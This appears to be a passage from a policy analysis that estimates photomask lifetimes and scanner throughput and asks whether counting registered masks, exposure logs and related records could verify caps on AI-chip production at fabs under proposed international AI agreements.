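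Cost is unlikely to stop a fab from replacing masks for a successful product. Printing 500,000 wafers takes 22 EUV masks beyond the original set. At AnandTech's 2021 figure of $300,000 each, they would cost $6.6 million, or about $13 per wafer. In the discussion with Russell, Levinson repeated a colleague's remark that a $10 million to $20 million mask set is just a tax on a complex logic chip whose design may cost hundreds of millions.

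High-NA scanners can add masks to the set because they expose only half the usual field at a time. A chip that fills a whole field needs two masks for one layer, with the two patterns stitched together on the wafer. Intel already uses high-NA for selected layers of some processors. ASML (2026) says customers can either stitch or arrange the design to fit today's masks. An AI processor that fills the whole field would have to be stitched or split into smaller chips. Intel and ASML are also working towards masks of 6 by 12 inches.

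### How fast one mask can print

A mask can be in only one scanner at a time, which limits how many wafers it can print in a month, however long it lasts. At Chen's rate of 10,000 wafers a week, one copy can print about 43,000 wafers in 30 days. A fab that wanted 100,000 wafers of one chip every month would need three copies of each EUV mask in use at once, even though a single copy could print all 100,000 before wearing out.

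The latest scanners are rated much faster than that. Finviz's *ASML's Latest EUV Breakthrough Puts Would-Be Rivals Further Behind* cites an ASML executive who put current output at about 220 wafers an hour and expected about 330 by the end of the decade. MarketBeat's *ASML Q1 2026 Pre Recorded Earnings Call Transcript* (2026) gives a specification of 260 an hour for the newer NXE:3800F. 凤凰网's Chinese news report *ASML：High NA EUV累计曝光超135万片晶圆，10台客户系统投运* (2026) gives 135 wafers an hour and 84% availability for high-NA machines.

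Measured or inferred output is far lower. Chen (2023), in *Assessing EUV Wafer Output*, calculated from ASML's fleet data that the average EUV scanner exposed 904 wafers a day in late 2022, after passing 1,000 in a couple of earlier quarters. Chen (2026), in *Estimating EUV Production Wafer Throughput in 2026*, estimated throughput from an order of about 40 scanners by the memory maker SK hynix. He assumed that 20 of them would print five layers on 100,000 wafers a month, or 833 wafers a day per scanner. If each could print 1,111 a day, the company would have needed only 15.

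| Basis | Wafers per day | Wafers per mask in 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| SK hynix order, as Chen interprets it | 833 to 1,111 | 25,000 to 33,000 |
| Average EUV scanner in late 2022 | 904 | 27,000 |
| Chen's pace in the mask-life estimate | 1,430 | 43,000 |
| High-NA, 135 an hour, 84% of the time | 2,720 | 82,000 |
| 220 an hour, 90% of the time | 4,750 | 143,000 |
| 260 an hour, 90% of the time | 5,620 | 168,000 |
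| 330 an hour, 90% of the time | 7,130 | 214,000 |

The SK hynix estimate is weak evidence because a company may order scanners for later growth or other products, and Chen guessed the figure of 20 machines. The 2022 average is better supported, but it covers every scanner in the field, including those idle, under repair or used for research.

The reason the average is low affects how many wafers a single mask can print. If scanners stand idle for lack of work, a fab can still run one popular product at close to full speed. If the layer needs a high dose of light, every wafer takes longer and better scheduling cannot help. ASML's *TWINSCAN NXE:3800E* rates the machine's output at a dose of 30 millijoules per square centimetre. Jones had heard from several lithographers that 5-nanometre production might need around 70, and he wrote that getting below 50 would take significant work on the resist.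 Russell said in the 2025 Semiconductor Engineering discussion that EUV layers need higher doses for the best printing, so practical output is below the specification.

Doubling the dose to 60 mJ/cm² would at worst halve the output of a 220-wafer-an-hour machine to 110, because loading and moving wafers would take no longer than before. At 90% use, one mask could still print about 71,000 wafers a month. The older figure of 43,000 a month is a reasonable working pace but not a ceiling, and a mask on a new scanner at the rated dose could print more than three times as many.

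If wear depends on the number of wafers and cleans, faster scanners use up a mask's life sooner without changing how many wafers it can print. At 143,000 wafers a month, a mask that can print 200,000 would last about six weeks and need cleaning roughly every four days. If each cleaning took a day, the mask would be out of use about a fifth of the time, and its monthly output would fall to about 115,000 wafers.

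### From wafers to chips

About 60 whole fields of 26 by 33 millimetres fit on a 300-millimetre wafer. The 96 or 110 exposures per wafer quoted for scanners are higher because they include smaller fields or partial ones at the edge. If each field holds one large processor, a mask that prints 200,000 wafers contributes to

200,000 × 60 = 12 million dies

A die is a single chip before packaging. The total of 12 million dies doesn't account for losses, so if 70% of them work, it falls to 8.4 million. At 60 dies per wafer, a mask that lasts only 50,000 wafers still prints 3 million dies before losses. If each processor joins two large dies in one package, the number of finished products would be halved.

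At 60 dies per wafer and a 70% yield, making one million working processors takes about 24,000 wafers. At 1,430 wafers a day, one copy of each EUV mask could print its layer on all of them in 17 days. Each mask would then have used about an eighth of its life if it lasts 200,000 wafers, or about half if it lasts 50,000.

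## What a count of registered masks says about a fab's output

Suppose an AI agreement lets a fab print 24,000 wafers a year of one large AI processor, enough for about a million working chips. The fab declares all 81 masks it holds for that chip: 11 bare EUV masks, a duplicate of each, and 59 masks of the 193 nm type. An inspector checks the serial numbers and finds nothing missing. The inspector now knows the fab can print the chip, but can't tell from the count whether it printed 500, 24,000 or 200,000 wafers in the past year.

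### What published proposals ask of fabs

Most proposals for verifying AI agreements would track the chips themselves. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla*, suggested monitoring the production lines of advanced fabs, for example with continuous video of key machines, to establish how many AI chips the world makes. At the time, fewer than two dozen facilities could make chips of the 14-nanometre generation or finer. A chain of custody would record who held each wafer from the time it left the fab until the finished chip reached its owner, and the most recent holder would be responsible for any wafer that disappeared.

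*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) adds a registry of production facilities and continuous monitoring inside fabs. Inspectors would use cameras, staff interviews and inventory audits to check that a fab has the capacity it claims and makes nothing unauthorised. Scher and Thiergart thought this could be ready in less than a year, given enough political will. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) suggests that inspectors could estimate the most chips a fab could make from its floor area or number of lithography machines.

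Some proposals would limit chip production. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists inspections to check that a fab stays below a maximum number of chips or makes only authorised designs. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty that would start monitoring at fabrication and stop production wherever tracking isn't possible. The treaty's governing council could also cap annual production, allowing enough to replace ageing chips and expand modestly but not to build a stockpile.

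*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for AI agreements and their verification, and none of the fab measures it lists involves counting masks. Six proposals include production tracking, three include fab inspections and two include production caps. The comparison groups similar policies together, so one of the eight may still mention masks in its details. Scher and Thiergart also discuss tracking component parts of the chip supply chain, from EUV machines to cleanroom equipment, and masks would count as components on a broad reading. The mask register examined here is therefore a hypothetical addition to these proposals.

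### Why the count gives no useful ceiling

Every wafer has to pass through every layer's mask, so the layer whose masks wear out first limits the total:

maximum wafers = the smallest value of (copies × life per copy) among the layers

In the example, if each copy of an EUV mask lasts 200,000 wafers, two copies last 400,000 in total. The 193 nm masks are assumed to last 500,000 wafers each, so the EUV masks limit output to 400,000 wafers, or almost 17 years of permitted production. If each EUV copy lasts only 50,000 wafers, the limit is 100,000, which is still more than four years of permitted production.

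The total number of masks doesn't determine this ceiling. A fab with ten copies of 69 masks and one copy of the seventieth holds 691 masks, but it can print only as many wafers as that one mask allows. A register would have to list the copies of each layer separately to establish it.

Fabs with the same chip can also have very different output for reasons unrelated to the number of masks:

| Masks registered | How the fab uses them | Wafers printed |
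|---|---|---|
| 70 | One copy of each, for a small order | 500 |
| 70 | One copy of each, with EUV masks that last 200,000 wafers | 200,000 |
| 81 | A duplicate of each EUV mask, to keep printing during cleaning | 24,000 |
| 103 | Four copies of each EUV mask, each retired after 50,000 wafers | 200,000 |

The two fabs with 70 masks differ 400-fold in output, and the fab with 103 masks prints no more than one of them.

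A fab partly decides when to retire a mask. If it wanted to exceed a production limit, it might keep using a worn mask and accept more faulty chips. Suppose it used each EUV mask for 400,000 wafers instead of the usual 200,000, and the yield on the extra wafers fell from 70% to 50%. Those extra wafers would still provide about 30 working processors each, or about 6 million in total. Nobody has published evidence that a mask would still print that well after so many cleans, but an inspector couldn't safely assume that the fab would stop at the usual age.

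Smaller violations are even harder to detect. An extra run of 5,000 wafers uses 2.5% of a 200,000-wafer mask life but produces about 300,000 large dies, of which about 210,000 would work at a 70% yield. If each working die matched an NVIDIA H100 processor, the run could fill two data centres with the equivalent of more than 100,000 H100s each. Scher and colleagues consider data centres of that size hard to hide, and they would monitor any cluster equivalent to more than 16 H100s.

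Such a run is too small to detect from mask wear. If a mask is retired when its tenth harmful particle lands, chance alone gives the lifetimes of identical masks a standard deviation of about 63,000 wafers, more than 12 times the size of the run.

The Chinese foundry SMIC could have made the main computing die for Huawei's AI chips with one mask set for each process it used. SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, reports that SMIC ran tens of thousands of wafers of the die on two generations of its process, and Micron gets hundreds of thousands of wafers from a 193i mask. AEI's *The Lithography Loophole* (2026), a think-tank report, says SMIC has already sold chips that compete with the American-led frontier and is developing a 5-nanometre process. SMIC relies on older lithography machines, so the shorter life of EUV masks doesn't limit its output.

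A register can also miss masks if it covers only part of a fab. At SMIC, an overhead track carries wafers between two buildings that effectively form one fab, although American export rules treat them as separate. An inspector who registered the masks in only one building could miss a second set in the other.

### What a count can do

A register is most useful for checking which designs a fab can print. A fab can't make a processor without the masks for it, so if a complete register lists no masks for that processor, the fab can't be making it.

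But it is hard to be sure that a register is complete. Without pods, a set of 70 masks takes up only about 10 litres, so a fab could hide it in a cupboard. The fab could hardly hide the scanners needed to use the masks.

A count also doesn't show what each mask prints. To find out, the inspector would need the design data and the expertise to interpret it. According to CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule*, even fabs had substantial trouble detecting customers who misstated what their designs could do. Scher and colleagues are more optimistic about recognising AI chips. They expect current ones to stand out for their matrix-multiplication circuits and their large amount of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which supplies data to the processor very quickly.

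Inspecting all 81 masks would take 287 hours, or 12 days of continuous machine time, at about five hours for each EUV mask and three for each of the others. Inspectors could save time by examining only the layers that best identify the design. Scher and Thiergart suggest reviewing chip designs and testing a few randomly selected chips to check that the fab made what it declared. This would reveal substitutions in the sampled chips without requiring inspectors to examine every mask.

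The number of copies of each mask also limits how fast a fab can print, but only loosely. In the example, the permitted output averages 2,000 wafers a month. With one copy of each EUV mask, a fab could print about 43,000 wafers a month at an ordinary pace, more than 20 times the permitted output. With the fastest current scanner running at its rated speed, it could print more than 80 times the permitted output.

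The fab will usually run out of scanner time before it runs out of mask copies. Let S be the number of EUV scanners, r the number of wafers each can expose in a month, m the number of EUV layers and c the number of copies of each mask. If the fab divides the work evenly,

limit from scanners = S × r / m

limit from masks = c × r

The masks limit output more tightly than the scanners do only if S is greater than c × m. With 11 EUV layers and two copies of each mask, that would take more than 22 EUV scanners working on this one chip. Scanner speed r appears in both limits, so it doesn't affect the comparison. This supports Wasil and colleagues' suggestion of counting lithography machines, although the number of scanners limits the fab's combined output of all chips, not the output of one design.

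Counting masks limits total output best when EUV masks wear out and the fab can't replace them freely. Suppose the agreement allows one copy of each EUV mask and no replacements. If the masks last 200,000 wafers on average, the first of the 11 would typically fail after four to five years of permitted production. If they last only 50,000 on average, and vary to the same degree, the first would typically fail after about 27,000 wafers, which is close to one year's allowance, so the limit would matter.

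The inspector wouldn't know in advance which figure applied, and the fab could make its masks last longer with cleaner scanners or gentler cleaning. The authority would also have to allow replacements for accidental damage, or a single electrostatic discharge or scratch could stop legal production. Controlling replacements would mean monitoring mask shops, including any that belong to the fab or its government. Given enough time, the fab might also redesign the chip to avoid EUV. It would then need five longer-lasting masks for each EUV layer, or about 55 in place of the 11.

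### What mask records could add

Records of how the fab used each mask would be much more informative than the number of masks. The table shows what those records might contain for a year at the permitted 24,000 wafers and for a year at 29,000. It assumes that the fab reprints 2% of wafers to correct mistakes, runs a print check every 100 wafers, and cleans an EUV mask once per 20,000 wafers on average.

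| Record | 24,000 wafers | 29,000 wafers |
|---|---|---|
| Wafer passes on each EUV layer, including rework and test wafers | 24,720 | 29,870 |
| Print checks on each EUV layer | 240 | 290 |
| Cleanings of all the EUV masks combined | About 13 | About 16 |
| EUV masks ordered to replace worn ones | 0 | 0 |

Exposure counts give the closest estimate of a fab's output, and fabs have reason to keep them because they help schedule requalification. If the counts were complete and honestly reported, an inspector could probably estimate output to within a few per cent after allowing for rework and test wafers. The counts should be in wafer passes, because the same number of field exposures could mean 25,000 wafers or only 21,800, depending on the number of fields per wafer.

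The inspector could also compare the records for different layers. A finished wafer has been through all 70 layers, so a fab that wanted to hide the extra run would have to change the records for every one. Some difference between layers is normal, because unfinished wafers have been through only the early ones. If each wafer takes three months to make, a fab that starts 2,000 a month has about 6,000 unfinished wafers. That is more than the hidden run, so the inspector would also need to count the unfinished wafers.

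**Requalification logs** could be almost as precise. If the fab ran a print check every 100 wafers, the number of checks would show its output to within about 100 wafers. But a fab could easily stretch the interval. With a check every 121 wafers, 240 checks would cover 29,000 wafers instead of 24,000. To detect this, the inspector would have to compare the dates of the checks with the exposure counts.

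**Cleaning logs** are much less precise because particles land at random. The extra run raises the expected number of cleanings from 13 to 16, but a count of 13 normally varies by three or four either way, so a year with 16 cleanings would look ordinary. Printing 100,000 wafers in a year would require about 55 cleanings, so a very large violation could show up in the logs. If the fab cleaned on a fixed schedule instead, the logs would be more regular but have the same weakness as the print checks.

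**Replacement orders** are too infrequent to measure annual output. At the permitted rate, a fab could go years without wearing out an EUV mask, and it might order one for other reasons, such as an accident or a design change. The orders are more useful for checking the register, because an outside mask shop's sales records could reveal copies that the fab hadn't declared. If the fab makes its own masks, the inspector has no outside sales records to compare.

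Verified destruction prevents a fab from reporting a mask as worn out and then continuing to use it, but it doesn't show how many wafers the mask has already printed. Inspectors can stop production of a design by destroying every copy of the mask for just one layer. Production may soon resume, though, because a commercial mask shop can often supply a replacement within three weeks.

Inspectors could also seal masks between authorised runs. The International Atomic Energy Agency uses seals in a similar way, and Scher and colleagues quote a figure of more than 23,000 installed at nuclear facilities. But the time a mask spends unsealed is only a rough guide to output. A scanner running at 220 wafers an hour for 90% of the time could print about 81,000 wafers in the 17 days it would take to print 24,000 at an ordinary pace.

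### Checking the records against wafers and scanners

A mask's exposure record covers only the wafers printed with that mask. If the fab printed the extra 5,000 wafers with an undeclared set, the records for the registered masks would be accurate and still add up to the permitted output. The inspector therefore needs to know how many wafers each scanner exposed with any mask, registered or not.

The extra run would add 55,000 wafer passes across the 11 EUV layers. A fab with 20 EUV scanners, each exposing 904 wafers a day (the 2022 average), makes about 6.6 million passes a year. The hidden run would be only 0.8% of that total, a difference that rework or recording errors could easily explain. Annual scanner totals are therefore too coarse to reveal the run, and inspectors would have to match each batch of wafers to a scanner and a mask.

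Wafer starts, the number of blank wafers that enter production, have a similar limitation. If a fab starts 40,000 wafers a month, the extra 5,000 are about 1% of a year's starts. A fab that makes several products could also print AI processors on wafers declared for a phone chip without changing the total. Mask records help because they connect each wafer to a design. A batch that appears in the wafer starts and scanner records but has no registered mask for some layer would need an explanation.

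However, the fab keeps all of these records and could falsify them so that they agree with each other. Chip designers face a similar problem when they send their designs to an outside foundry. According to the University of Florida course slides *Hardware Metering* (2018), making chips is simple and cheap once the mask exists, and the design's owner has difficulty tracking how many the foundry produces.

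Finished chips could provide a partly independent check. Cankaya writes in *TSMC most definitely has a golden record of all AI chips* that manufacturers commonly burn an electronic identifier into each die, which typically records its batch, wafer and position on the wafer. The hidden 5,000 wafers would make up 200 batches of 25, so a chip from any of them could expose the run if its batch wasn't on the declared list. A dishonest fab might copy identifiers from declared batches, but then two chips would have the same identifier. Either way, inspectors would first have to find a chip from the hidden run.

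The fab's staff are another source of evidence. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six layers of verification for large-scale AI development, three of which rely on whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. The same methods could help at a fab, where the engineers who schedule scanners and the technicians who handle masks would probably notice an undeclared mask set in regular use.

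The later stages of production can be checked without relying on the fab. The 210,000 working dies from the hidden run would need packaging and, for most AI processors, high-bandwidth memory. Scher and colleagues would monitor both stages as well as the fab. Only three companies make most of this memory, as Koopmanschap and Barten note, so a fab that hid the wafers would also need a buyer who could obtain the memory without attracting attention.
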